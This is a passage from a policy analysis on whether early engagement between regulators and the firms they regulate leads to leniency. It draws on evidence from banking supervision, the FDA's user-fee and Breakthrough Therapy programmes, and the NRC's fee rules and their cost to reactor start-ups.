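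If the 4% reduction also held for a reactor review that would otherwise raise 100 concerns, the staff would miss four, and the harm would depend on which four. The study counted violations without weighing how dangerous they were, so it can't show whether familiar auditors miss locked fire exits or poorly stocked first-aid boxes. The figure for regulators could also be larger or smaller. NRC staff may spend years on one design, which gives attachment and narrow attention more time to develop, but a reactor design is also far harder to understand than a garment factory, so what they learn is more useful.

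Research on lending is similarly mixed on personal ties. Doering (2018), in *Risks, Returns, and Relational Lending*, suggests that a personal relationship should help a lender avoid or resolve a client's problems, but may also lead the lender to stay committed for too long. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* compared small Texas banks from 1994 to 2002 and found that those in smaller counties escalated their commitment to bad loans more than those in larger ones. One likely reason is that lenders in small places know their borrowers better. But county size is only a rough measure of closeness, because a bank in a small county may also have fewer other customers and may lose more if a local employer fails.

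Patience with a borrower can also be justified. According to the Texas study, small firms with strong ties to their bank may benefit from continued access to credit. Some of those firms will recover, and a lender who knows them well may be able to tell which. Similarly, a reviewer who has worked with a company for years may know that its engineers can fix a fault, and so ask for a repair where a stranger would refuse the application.

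### Supervisors stationed inside banks

Long pre-application contact resembles the work of supervisors based on a bank's premises more than that of auditors who visit for a day. These supervisors are public employees who stay for long periods and are supposed to raise problems before they become serious. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest US banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review what had gone wrong.

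According to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim's 2009 report described a culture of groupthink. Managers sought consensus and sent findings through several layers of vetting, which watered them down. Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted a superior. Some staff acted as gatekeepers and used their authority to protect the banks they supervised. Several people told Beim that supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference" and so were less forceful in finding and pursuing problems. One supervisor at the New York Fed described the experience as regulatory capture.

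The report is good evidence that insiders saw a problem, but much weaker evidence that working inside the banks caused it. Beim asked people to explain a disaster that had already happened, and he had no comparison group of examiners who supervised similar banks from a distance. Several of the faults he found lay within the New York Fed itself. An examiner who fears contradicting a superior will keep quiet whether they work at the bank or at headquarters, so moving them to headquarters would only reduce what they see.

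The gatekeepers are more relevant to early engagement. If one official controls a regulator's contact with a company, colleagues depend on that official for information, and the official can protect the company without persuading anyone that it is safe. In a pre-application programme, the project manager who arranges the meetings and passes on the documents could easily become such a gatekeeper. Publishing the correspondence, as the NRC mostly does, limits this danger.

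Concerns continued after the report. Hockett (2014), a financial regulation specialist who had recently worked in the New York Fed's legal department, testified to the Senate about possible failures to carry out recommendations such as Beim's, after journalists had reported on the matter.

Better evidence would come from comparing how long-serving and newly arrived examiners rate the same bank, and then checking whose ratings gave earlier warning of trouble. Harsher ratings from newcomers would not be enough to show capture, since newcomers might be free of the bank's influence or might not yet understand its business. Examiners' moves to jobs at banks are just as ambiguous. A bank might hire a former examiner as a reward for leniency, or because a strict examiner knows the rules best.

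### A direct test of advising, then judging

There seems to be no published study in which researchers had some safety reviewers advise an applicant, kept similar reviewers away, and then asked both groups to judge the finished application. The Gujarat trial randomised the auditors' assignments and pay, but not whether they gave advice. The banking studies concern people who had lent money, and the factory study concerns repeat visits. Any claim that pre-application meetings do or don't make reviewers lenient is therefore an extrapolation from related cases.

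A regulator could run such a test without waiting for products to fail. It could commission mock applications, have engineers plant known flaws in them, and randomly assign half the reviewers to advise on early drafts. All the reviewers would then assess the final version separately. Those who had not advised would need the written record of the meetings, because otherwise the two groups would differ in what they knew as well as in what they had committed themselves to.

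Comparing different parts of the application would be most informative. If early contact mainly improves understanding, advisers should catch more flaws than other reviewers in every part, including those they had worked on. If it mainly creates commitment, they should do worse on the parts they had approved in draft, especially when the flaw lies in their own advice. If they do worse only on the parts they never discussed, the problem is more likely to be narrow attention, which a fresh reviewer for those parts could fix.

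The experiment would need a manageable number of reviewers. Suppose fresh reviewers would catch 60% of the flaws in parts that the advisers had approved, and the advisers would catch 50%. A researcher would need about 400 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty reviewers in each group, with eight such flaws each, would supply them, although the researcher would need somewhat more if some reviewers were consistently better than others. A mock review would lack the pressure of a real one, in which refusal might end a company and embarrass an agency. It would probably underestimate any bias that comes from fear of those consequences, so a finding of no difference would be less conclusive than a finding that advisers missed more.

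## Drug-approval statistics: did industry fees make the FDA more lenient?

Researchers have far more decisions to study in drug approval than in reactor licensing. The evidence gives some reason to worry about the FDA's review deadlines, but studies conflict on whether faster reviews lead to more side effects. The most detailed study of intensive early advice found no increase in side effects during a drug's first months on the market. None of this research isolates the effect of the fees, because fees and deadlines were introduced together in 1992 and have changed together since.

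### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Taxpayers alone paid for drug reviews before 1992, and the reviews were slow. The median time to approval was 29 months in 1987, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. People dying of AIDS were asking to take greater risks on new treatments. David Kessler, who ran the agency in the 1990s, told the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that he would have much preferred money from Congress to industry fees but thought it unrealistic (*Drug Money*, 2016).

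The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let drug companies pay for extra reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. Under the current targets, it should decide 90% of standard applications for entirely new drugs within 12 months of submission, and 90% of priority ones within eight. The median time from application to approval for new medicines fell from 19.1 months in 1993 to 8.5 months in 2015, according to an FDA analysis cited by POGO.

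Industry fees paid for 7% of the drug-review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Over the same period the programme's yearly spending rose from $135 million to $1.78 billion. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025.

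The Act expires every five years, and the agency has made new commitments at each renewal. The agreement for 1998–2002 shortened the review targets, and the next one added contact with companies during the first round of review. The current agreement, for 2023–2027, created new types of meeting and contains more than 250 commitments besides the review targets. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article about the FDA's approval of an Alzheimer's drug, argues that faster reviews with fewer rounds have made the agency and the industry more cooperative.

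Companies now ask for many more meetings, but most of the growth seems to come from having more drugs in development. Requests rose from an average of 2,954 a year in 2013–2017 to 4,680 in 2023–2024, although the number of applications stayed at about 142 a year. The rise doesn't show that each drug gets much more early contact, because active permissions to test drugs in people also rose, by 51%, and requests per permission barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.40.

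### The renewal due in 2027

Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter", which lists what the agency will do in return for the fees. The latest round took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. The law also requires monthly discussions with patient and consumer groups during the negotiations. In the previous round, the FDA held only six of these in more than a year, according to an article by Yale researchers that Hayes (2025) describes in *Yale experts urge reforming*. This time it held at least seven. The seventh was a half-hour online meeting in May 2026, held mainly to confirm that the talks with industry were over, according to a summary from the FDA (2026).

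*Industry and consumer groups call for improved review practices* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes a coalition of 13 patient and health groups complaining that its members "can neither attend the meetings nor watch them". The agency must publish minutes of its sessions with industry within 30 days, so outsiders can follow the bargaining but can't take part in it. The separate discussions may not do much to offset industry's influence either. POGO examined the 42 groups listed as participants in the 2015–2016 round and found that drug companies funded more than 90% of them.

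Drug companies can bargain successfully over what they pay the FDA, but that is little evidence of whether they can get a weak drug approved. At one stage the FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. By April 2026, the draft deal instead offered a $2 million fee cut for running them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

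The FDA published the proposed letter, which covers 2028–2032, in August 2026 and took public comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The agency's authority to collect the fees ends on 30 September 2027 unless Congress passes a law to renew it. After the November 2026 midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

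The PDUFA VIII proposal would add more early contact between companies and the FDA. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), companies could meet the agency about their factories three to six months before applying. The FDA would also prioritize reviewing the plans for a drug's most important trials. If an inspection found faults at a factory, the agency could extend the review deadline once, by three months, while the company responded.

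An outside assessor would study first-round reviews, partly to help reduce avoidable refusals. The study might show whether better communication prevents refusals, but the law firm's account of it mentions no check on how approved drugs later perform. Without that check, the assessor could not tell whether a fall in refusals came from good advice or from leniency.

### How fees could affect a decision

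Industry fees supplied more than three-quarters of the FDA's drug-review budget, money the agency could not easily replace. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* (2006), part of a report by an Institute of Medicine committee, describes staff who knew that they or their colleagues might lose their jobs if displeased companies got the fees abolished and Congress did not replace the money.

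Approving a particular drug does not bring the agency more money, though, because the agency divides a yearly revenue target among the companies that pay. One more approved drug in fiscal year 2025 would have made each of the 2,929 annual fees of about $404,000 slightly smaller. The industry's usual defence, that no fee depends on the outcome of a review, is therefore accurate. Any pressure from the fees has to affect the agency as a whole, for example through managers who want the next renewal to go smoothly.

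Deadlines put pressure on reviewers more directly. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, but deadlines would still favour approval if refusals took more work to justify, or if rushed reviewers missed faults they would otherwise have found. The targets let the agency miss one deadline in ten. But the Institute of Medicine committee thought managers were under pressure to meet the targets, because the industry would demand changes at the next negotiation if the agency consistently missed them.

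The FDA meets its review deadlines more often than its meeting deadlines. It reports that in fiscal year 2023 it decided 92% of priority applications and all standard applications for entirely new drugs on time. For the main types of meeting, it scheduled only 74% to 84% on time. When the agency is short of staff, early advice seems to be delayed before decisions are.

Fee negotiations could also change the rules of evidence, although the FDA says in its slides that the talks involve no discussion of policy, and the industry maintains that the fee programme cannot be used to change policy. In the letter that came out of the 2015–2016 talks, the agency promised to pursue the use of "real-world evidence", meaning data from outside conventional controlled trials, such as medical records. According to POGO, this was on the industry's wish list. The current agreement set up a pilot programme for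 such evidence, and the proposed one would make it part of routine review.

Carpenter told POGO that unless real-world evidence followed the principles of good trials, such as comparing a drug with a placebo, using it would be "a departure from rigorous science". Other researchers may see such evidence as a sensible way to learn about rare diseases. Either way, a change in the evidence the FDA accepts affects every later application, and it could lower the standard for approval even if no reviewer is lenient. A study that compares drugs approved under the same rules would not detect that lower standard.

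An agency can charge fees without this kind of bargaining. The NRC also depends on fees, but it proposes the amounts each year through its normal rule-making process, in which reactor owners can comment like anyone else. Comparing the two agencies might help separate the effect of industry money from that of industry negotiation, but reactors and drugs differ in so many other ways that the result would be hard to interpret.

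### Approval rates, deadlines and speed

Critics often point to the approval rate. The FDA approved 36% of the new medicines submitted in fiscal year 1993 on the first try, and 95% of those submitted in fiscal year 2015, according to POGO. The 95% comes from an analysis in December 2015 and covers only the applications the agency had already decided. A standard application from the spring of 2015 was not due for a decision until the spring of 2016, so the figure leaves out many slower cases, which probably included more refusals.

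First-try approvals can also rise because companies fix problems before they apply instead of after a refusal. The share of drugs that eventually won approval rose much less, from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*.

According to POGO's summary of a study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the FDA tended to make its approval decisions in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. For example, manufacturers were more likely to withdraw them from the market, and their labels were more likely to gain major warnings.

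This is close to an outcome test. Because it compares drugs approved under the same fee system, the fees alone cannot easily explain the difference. The difficulty of the applications might explain it, since reviewers probably finish simple cases early and spend longest on the worrying ones. Looking at drugs approved after their deadlines would help check this. If difficulty were the cause, those drugs should have at least as many problems as the ones approved just in time. If they had fewer, the rush to meet the deadline would be the more likely cause. The FDA disputed the 2008 findings, so they are better treated as a warning about deadlines than as a settled result.

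Small numbers limit all such studies. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) covers 396 entirely new drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2018, or about 30 a year. An outcome test would need roughly 400 drugs to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 20%, and all of them would have to be narrow approvals. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 150 years of approvals. New warnings are fairly common, so drug statistics may show whether leniency leads to more of them long before they can show whether it leads to more withdrawals.

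Studies have reached different conclusions about whether shorter reviews are linked to more reported side effects. Chandra and colleagues cite Olson (2008) among those that found a link and Philipson and colleagues (2008) among those that did not. One possible reason is how researchers count side effects. Chandra and colleagues note that most earlier work counted reports without adjusting for the number of users. The FDA tends to review important drugs faster, and doctors may then prescribe them widely. Suppose a slowly reviewed drug has 10,000 users and 100 reports of side effects, while a quickly reviewed one has 30,000 users and 300 reports. The quickly reviewed drug has three times as many reports but is no more dangerous to each patient.

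The fees may also have affected how many safety problems anyone noticed. At first, the law barred the FDA from spending fee revenue on monitoring drugs after approval, and from 2003 it allowed only limited spending. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of fee-funded review staff rose from 600 to 1,320, while the office that monitored the safety of drugs on the market grew from 52 people to 90, according to the National Academies. Weak monitoring leaves dangerous drugs on sale for longer, even if reviewers applied a proper standard when approving them. It also makes problems harder for researchers to detect, so a study that finds no rise in safety problems after 1992 is less reassuring.

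### What reviewers said about the pressure

Staff accounts help explain how a deadline might lead to a bad decision. Ron Kavanagh, who reviewed drugs at the FDA from 1998 to 2008, told POGO that a company's submission could run to 160,000 pages, not counting the supporting data. He said that managers told reviewers not to worry about studying all of it, and that he barely met his deadlines even after leaving parts unread. In a 2007 email, he wrote that he would rather risk a poor performance rating than cut short his work on a possible safety problem, and the agency later fired him.

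Kavanagh had a grievance, but John Jenkins, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, had made part of the same complaint. After a staff meeting in 2007, Jenkins thanked employees for being frank about the pressures they faced, and conceded that the office had far too few staff and could not do everything expected of it. Neither account mentions early meetings with companies. Both describe too much work and too little time, which more reviewers or longer deadlines could relieve.

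The Institute of Medicine committee heard a wider range of views. Some staff at the FDA's drug centre noticed no effect of the fees on their daily work and supported the system. Others complained of the workload and time pressure. Managers tended to defend the deadlines as goals that any responsible agency should have, whoever paid for it. Some reviewers found the six-month priority reviews hardest, and some also blamed badly organised applications or poor management by their supervisors.

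The committee did not say how many people held each view, so its account cannot show how common the pressure was. The split between managers and reviewers is still informative because each group sees a different part of the problem. Managers negotiate the deadlines and answer for missing them, while reviewers have to read the files. The committee did not object in principle to performance goals. It was more troubled by the limits on how the agency could spend the fees, and it wanted Congress to pay for the new safety work it recommended.

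Reviewers sometimes resist approval, and the agency faces pressures other than fees and deadlines. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys, over strong objections from its scientists. The company had usable data from only 11 patients, according to a memo by Ellis Unger, who headed one of the agency's drug evaluation offices. Patients and parents had campaigned hard for the drug. Unger and his colleagues argued against approval even though they knew the application well, the opposite of what we would expect from reviewer commitment.

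### Intensive early advice: the Breakthrough Therapy designation

In 2012 Congress created the Breakthrough Therapy designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and show early signs of working much better than existing treatments. The FDA gives the makers of these drugs intensive advice on trial design and involves its senior managers. The agency got no extra money for this, and the legal standard for approval stayed the same, so the designation comes close to a test of early contact without a change in fees. It is also a good place to look for reviewer commitment, because its promised benefits to companies include the agency's "organizational commitment".

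Of the 396 drugs that Chandra and colleagues collected, 60 had the designation. These were more often cancer drugs and had higher rates of reported side effects, so a simple comparison with other drugs would have been misleading. The researchers instead matched them to similar drugs from before the programme began, which would probably have qualified if it had existed. The matching used features such as disease type, known safety warnings and use of the FDA's other programmes for speeding up drugs. They also matched 167 drugs without the designation to similar earlier ones, and used the change over time in that group to estimate what would have happened to the designated drugs without the designation.

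The designation shortened the time from the start of a drug's final trials to its application by 23%. A second method put the saving at 356 days, against an average of 1,458. The FDA did not review applications any faster, so the saving came from the trials and not from a hastier decision. The researchers found no such saving from Fast Track, an older programme that offers many of the same benefits but not the intensive advice. Stern (2024), one of the same researchers, later compared designated drugs with others that FDA experts had picked as comparable, and found a 30% reduction in the time from the meeting after the mid-stage trials to approval.

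To measure safety, the researchers divided the number of side-effect reports for each drug by its use, which they estimated from insurance records of prescriptions. They detected no increase for designated drugs in the first two to six months after approval, and could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the monthly rate. The total number of reports did rise, which is consistent with doctors prescribing the designated drugs more widely. A study of totals could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion.

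This is the best statistical evidence against the fear that close early contact lets dangerous drugs through. But it covers only a short period, and some side effects take years to appear. The programme also selects drugs that already look unusually good, so few are likely to be approved only narrowly.

Reports of side effects also can't show whether a drug works, which matters because the designation changed how companies tested their drugs. The final trials of designated drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting the drug. Without these precautions, researchers can more easily mistake the effects of patients' hope, or of one group being healthier, for a benefit of the drug.

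Simpler trials are sometimes good enough. If tumours shrink after treatment in a cancer that otherwise only gets worse, a comparison group may add little, and denying patients the drug may be unethical. Chandra and colleagues, one of whom worked at the FDA, point out that the agency's flexibility is supposed to depend on the disease, not the designation. However, their matching used only 14 broad categories of disease, so it cannot show whether the agency accepted simpler trials because the particular diseases justified them or because its managers had become invested in the drugs. To find out, someone would have to check whether the designated drugs worked as well in ordinary use as their trials suggested.

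The designation saved more time in the final trials for firms that had brought few drugs to market than for experienced firms, and the effect was also statistically clearer for the less experienced group. Experienced firms probably already knew much of what the FDA's advisers had to tell them. Intensive advice seems to have given less experienced firms some of the benefit of familiarity that Carpenter's model describes. But a company had to show strong early results to get this advice, and many small firms run out of money before they have any.

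## Fee records and firm-size data: who can afford early engagement

The breakthrough programme seemed to help inexperienced drug firms most, but the FDA didn't bill them by the hour for advice. The NRC does, so its fee records show what early advice costs and which firms would struggle to pay for it. At current rates, a start-up can afford to have a few white papers reviewed, but a long programme of early reviews could take a tenth or more of its capital. Studies of drugs and medical devices show that company size and experience also matter there, though they rarely separate the effect of money from the effects of experience or better products.

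### How reactor companies came to pay for their own reviews

Reactor companies once paid very little in fees. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, introduced flat licence fees in 1968. In *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation*, Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra (2021) calculate that the fee for a large reactor would have been about $314,000 in 2020 dollars. They wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors and wants lower fees. Most applicants in 1968 were big electricity utilities, which could recover the cost from their customers.

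Congress raised the fees in the 1980s to relieve the federal budget. A 1986 law made the NRC collect up to 33% of its budget from the industry, a later law raised the share to 45%, and the 1990 budget law raised it to 100%. Before the 1990 law passed, the two senior members of the Senate committee that oversaw the NRC called an increase on this scale "both impractical and inequitable". They argued that the agency could not match such large fees to the services it provided, and that companies under other regulators did not bear the same burden. Congress later lowered the share in steps to 90%, on the grounds that about a tenth of the NRC's work, such as its international programmes, did not serve the industry.

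The requirement to recover 90% of its budget through fees made it hard for the NRC to prepare for new kinds of reactor. If Congress gave the agency an extra $1 million to study them, it had to bill its licence holders another $9 million, according to a Senate report that Gilbert and colleagues quote. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 removed this problem. The NRC now subtracts the cost of certain activities from its budget, including writing rules for advanced reactors, and recovers about 100% of the rest through fees. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate the NRC charges companies developing advanced reactors, starting in October 2025.

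According to its annual fee rule, the NRC (2026) had to recover $818.8 million for fiscal year 2026. It expected $188.2 million from service fees, which include the hourly charges, and $630.6 million from annual fees on licence holders. The 95 operating power reactors pay most of the annual fees, at about $5.6 million each. The money goes to the Treasury and Congress sets the NRC's budget, so reviewers cannot raise the agency's income by spending more hours with an applicant. If fees buy influence at the NRC, the owners of existing reactors are better placed to gain it than a start-up with a new design.

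### What an early question costs

After the free introductory meeting, technical discussion costs $337 per staff hour at the full rate and $154 for eligible advanced-reactor companies.

The full and reduced rates differ mostly because of overhead. To set the full rate, the NRC adds up the costs of paying its reviewers, supporting them and running the agency, then divides the total by the hours reviewers spend on direct work. The reduced rate counts only the pay of staff who work directly on reactor safety. The full rate can therefore rise when the agency shrinks. It rose from $318 in 2026 mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff to spread its overhead across.

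To get the reduced rate before it applies for a licence, a company must first send the NRC a plan for licensing an advanced reactor, and the rate covers only work that the plan describes. The NRC says it charges the full rate for a topical report that the plan leaves out, unless the company revises the plan. A firm with experienced licensing staff will probably list every document it might submit. A newcomer that doesn't know the rule could pay more than double the reduced rate for work on a question it didn't expect.

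The discount for companies that have not yet applied ends on 30 September 2030, while the discount for applicants continues. At today's rates, an hour of early advice would then cost more than twice as much as an hour of formal review. Firms short of money would have a reason to apply without early advice and learn of any problems afterward.

Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has also capped what it charges to review an application. For an advanced reactor, the cap is about $10 million for a construction permit and $17 million for certifying an entirely new design. The agency can raise a company's cap only if the company causes serious delay or extra work.

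These caps do not cover pre-application work. Some commenters asked the NRC to cap the cost of topical reports from companies that have not yet applied, but it refused because it wanted to keep voluntary early engagement flexible. The agency can set a lower cap for an individual application, and it expects good early engagement to lead to lower caps. A company that can afford an uncapped bill before it applies may therefore get a cheaper and more predictable review later.

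### A start-up and a large firm

In a hypothetical example, two companies each want early engagement that takes 20,000 hours of NRC staff time. One is a start-up with $30 million in capital, and the other is a firm with $3 billion.

| | Full rate ($337) | Reduced rate ($154) |
|---|---|---|
| Bill for 20,000 hours | $6.74 million | $3.08 million |
| Share of the start-up's capital | 22% | 10% |
| Share of the large firm's capital | 0.2% | 0.1% |

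The discount saves each company the same $3.66 million, because eligibility depends on reactor type, not firm size. The discount makes early engagement much more affordable for the start-up, but the share of its capital that the start-up pays is still a hundred times its rival's.

Twenty thousand hours is a big programme, but NuScale's was bigger. The company paid $12 million before its first application, enough for roughly 43,000 hours at $280 an hour, about the NRC's rate in the mid-2010s. A start-up could ask for much less. Ten white papers of typical length would cost it $154,000 to $231,000 at the reduced rate, or less than 1% of its capital, so fees alone should not stop it from asking a few well-chosen questions.

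Binding answers can cost far more. The NRC caps the cost of a topical report at $3.2 million for a company that already has a licence or an application under review. The agency set its caps high enough to cover difficult cases, so most reports probably cost less, but a start-up can't be sure in advance that its own will.

The formal review costs even more. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) lists six completed reviews of reactor designs, each of which took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours, not counting early engagement. At the average of 179,395 hours, a review would cost $60 million at the full rate and $28 million at the reduced rate.

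Even these sums are small compared with the cost of the engineering. *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (Bradford, 2015) describes a small-reactor developer that had spent about $300 million on its design, including only $4 million on NRC fees for several years of early contact. Bradford, who ran the NRC's advanced-reactor branch, put the fees for certifying recent large designs at $50 million to $75 million each. Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the cost of designing a large reactor at $1 billion to $2 billion as of 2015 in *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023). The fees would then be between 2.5% and 7.5% of that cost.

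NuScale also spent far more on preparing its application than on NRC fees. The information for the application took more than $500 million and two million hours of labour, according to Business Wire. Gilbert and colleagues estimate the company's NRC fees at $70 million. The start-up in the example could not finish a design like NuScale's even if the NRC charged nothing.

A young company raises money in rounds. It may need to show investors some progress with the regulator before they will fund the next stage of design, and it has to pay the fees for that progress years before it sells anything. Fees can therefore matter more to its survival than their share of the final cost suggests.

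Uncertainty about the bill is also a problem for small firms. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) says the agency gave NuScale a 42-month schedule for its design review but no estimate of the hours. The agency finished on schedule but exceeded its internal estimates along the way. NuScale caused some of the extra work by applying before it had finished testing a valve in its emergency cooling system and by making substantial design changes during the review. An overrun of several million dollars that a large firm can absorb may force a small one to stop and look for new investors.

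### The argument over who should pay

Critics of hourly billing say it discourages companies from asking questions. A little direct evidence supports this. In a 1990 NRC survey of nuclear operators, one respondent said fees discouraged companies from submitting topical reports that could have improved safety or efficiency, though one reply does not show how common the problem was.

A second complaint is that the first company with a new technology pays to educate its regulator. Rod Adams, who founded a reactor company that later closed, commented under Bradford's article that a developer might have to pay $5,600 an hour to teach a class of 20 NRC staff. At today's reduced rate, the same class would cost $3,080 an hour, or about $139,000 for a 45-hour course, which most developers could afford. But the first developer also pays for what reviewers learn while working through its application,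 and later companies with similar designs benefit without paying for it.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that Congress should remove or greatly reduce fees for new applicants, or at least stop charging for pre-application work. They point out that the FAA does not charge manufacturers for reviewing aircraft designs. They also argue that taxpayers already pay some NRC fees through Energy Department grants to reactor developers, but only for the companies the department selects. Paying for reviews directly would spread the help more evenly.

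Their case that fees have held back the industry is weaker. They observed in 2021 that no reactor licensed since the 1990 law had started operating, but accepted that wider economic problems had caused the lack of construction. Two such reactors have since started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia under the same fee system. The reactors cost tens of billions of dollars, so NRC fees can hardly have determined whether anyone built them.

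Those who defend charging the developer argue that no one else should pay for a private company's licence. If the developer doesn't pay, the cost falls on taxpayers or on the owners of existing reactors, who may pass it on to their customers. One commenter on the 2026 fee rule urged the NRC not to make existing licence holders pay for the discount. Under the ADVANCE Act, the agency does not recover from industry the overhead not charged because of the discount, so taxpayers cover it. This came to $19.4 million in fiscal year 2026.

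Hourly fees also give companies a reason to prepare well. Bradford notes that incomplete or inadequate information makes a review more expensive because staff spend longer getting the data they need. If early advice were free, some companies would submit rough drafts and let the NRC find the faults. Giving each small firm a limited number of free hours would make its first few questions affordable and keep some of the incentive to prepare.

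Another objection is that cutting fees could weaken the regulator. Some commenters warned that caps would make NRC staff reluctant to do work that might take a review over its limit. The NRC replied that caps would instead encourage staff to find important safety issues early and work more efficiently. If a review exceeds its cap and the applicant is not at fault, staff will continue the review, but neither the applicant nor other licence holders will pay for the excess.

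The NRC's fee caps would require reviews to become much more efficient. For certifying an entirely new design, it published a cap of $33.6 million at the full hourly rate and $17.0 million at the reduced rate. Both allow for the same staff hours and contractor costs, so the difference between them implies about 90,700 staff hours and $3 million for contractors. Those hours are half the average for the six completed reviews and fewer than the quickest of them took. Better-prepared applications and simpler designs might make this realistic. If they don't, managers will have a financial reason to discourage further questions or to move difficult work into the uncapped period before the application.

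Dependence on fees can weaken a regulator too. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the NRC cannot easily hire and train specialists before a company arrives to pay for them, so the first applicants meet reviewers who are still learning. More public money would help, but it would also make the agency more dependent on Congress's yearly funding decisions.

### Firm size and approval in medicine

Studies of medicine offer some evidence on whether richer companies get better results, but none of the studies below randomly assigned companies to receive early advice.

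*Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson, 1997) found that a company's characteristics helped predict how long the FDA took to approve its drug, even after allowing for differences between drugs. Companies that invested more heavily in research tended to get faster decisions. This suggests that skill or better applications mattered, and not only wealth, since a small company can be research-intensive and a rich one may not be. But research-intensive companies may also have had better drugs in ways the data did not capture. Faster reviews are not evidence of leniency, because a clear application takes less time to check.

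Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, found that drugs entering a market later waited longer for approval than earlier ones, as Carpenter's 2004 model predicts. Money may matter indirectly, since richer companies often reach a new market first, but a small company that arrived first should still benefit. Some of the difference in waiting times may also arise because a fifth treatment for a disease usually offers patients less than the first did.

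Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent about 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first entrants, as one would expect if they were less able to pay for the delay.

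The technical novelty of a device did not explain much of the delay. Reviews became faster once the FDA published guidelines on what evidence it wanted, so its own inexperience was probably an important cause. Better products are a less likely explanation for the faster reviews, because the guidelines did not change the devices already under development. The first reactor developers may similarly be paying for reviewers to work out standards that later companies can simply read. If regulators published guidance promptly after each new kind of review, small firms would get some of that knowledge without paying for meetings.

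The closest evidence on early engagement comes from Europe, where drug companies can pay the European Medicines Agency for "scientific advice" on their plans for testing a drug. Regnstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Factors Associated with Success of Market Authorisation Applications*, studied 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007. Of these, 137 (73%) succeeded, and larger companies did better than smaller ones. Companies that had taken advice were not clearly more successful than others. Success was associated with following the advice on matters such as what the main trials should measure and what the drug should be compared with.

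*Impact of Scientific Advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar difference for applications from 2008 to 2012. More than four in five succeeded when the company had followed the agency's advice on its main trials, compared with about two in five when the company had kept plans that the agency had objected to.

Companies that follow the agency's advice succeed twice as often as those that don't, but money could account for much of this difference. Suppose the agency tells 100 companies to run a larger trial, and half of their drugs work. Sixty companies can afford the larger trial, which identifies every drug that works, so 30 of them win approval. The other 40 run the smaller trial, which identifies only half of the drugs that work, so 10 of them win approval. The success rates are 50% and 25%. The two groups had equally good drugs and understood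 the advice equally well, but the advice helped only the group that could afford to follow it.

Experience and product quality could also contribute. Companies that have run many trials may find the advice easier to apply, and a company that already doubts its drug may not want to spend more on testing it. Reviewers might also be reluctant to criticise a trial design they had endorsed, because the committee that adopts the agency's scientific advice also recommends whether to approve the drug. Or they might approve the drug because the trial answered the right question. The European figures cannot separate these explanations, because they count approvals and not what happened to patients afterwards.

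### Waivers for small companies

Regulators can reduce unequal access by charging small companies less. Under US drug law, a company with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application if it has no drug on the market. In fiscal year 2025 that waiver was worth up to $4.3 million. The FDA doesn't charge separately for ordinary development meetings, so the company can get most of its early advice before paying any fee.

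The NRC's help for small organisations does much less for reactor start-ups than for users of radioactive material, such as small clinics and industrial firms. The agency limits the annual fee for some small licence holders to $1,100 or $5,800 per category of licence, depending on their size, but this does not reduce the hourly bill for a reactor company that has no licence yet.

A 2018 law lets the Energy Department give grants covering up to 80% of the NRC's fees for developing an advanced reactor, including fees for pre-application reviews. With a grant for the full 80%, the start-up in the earlier example would pay $616,000 of its $3.08 million bill, or about 2% of its capital. In 2021 Gilbert and colleagues found no sign that the programme had started or received money, but Congress has since funded it, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. Companies still have to apply for the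 grants and report on how they use them, which is easier for a firm with staff to spare.

Europe introduced discounts for small and medium-sized companies at the end of 2005, including a 90% cut in the fee for scientific advice. The discounts could help researchers find out what holds small companies back. If the main obstacle was the price of advice, small companies should have asked for more of it and succeeded more often. If it was the cost of better trials, they should have asked for more advice but been unable to follow it.

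## Investigations and staff surveys: FAA delegation to Boeing

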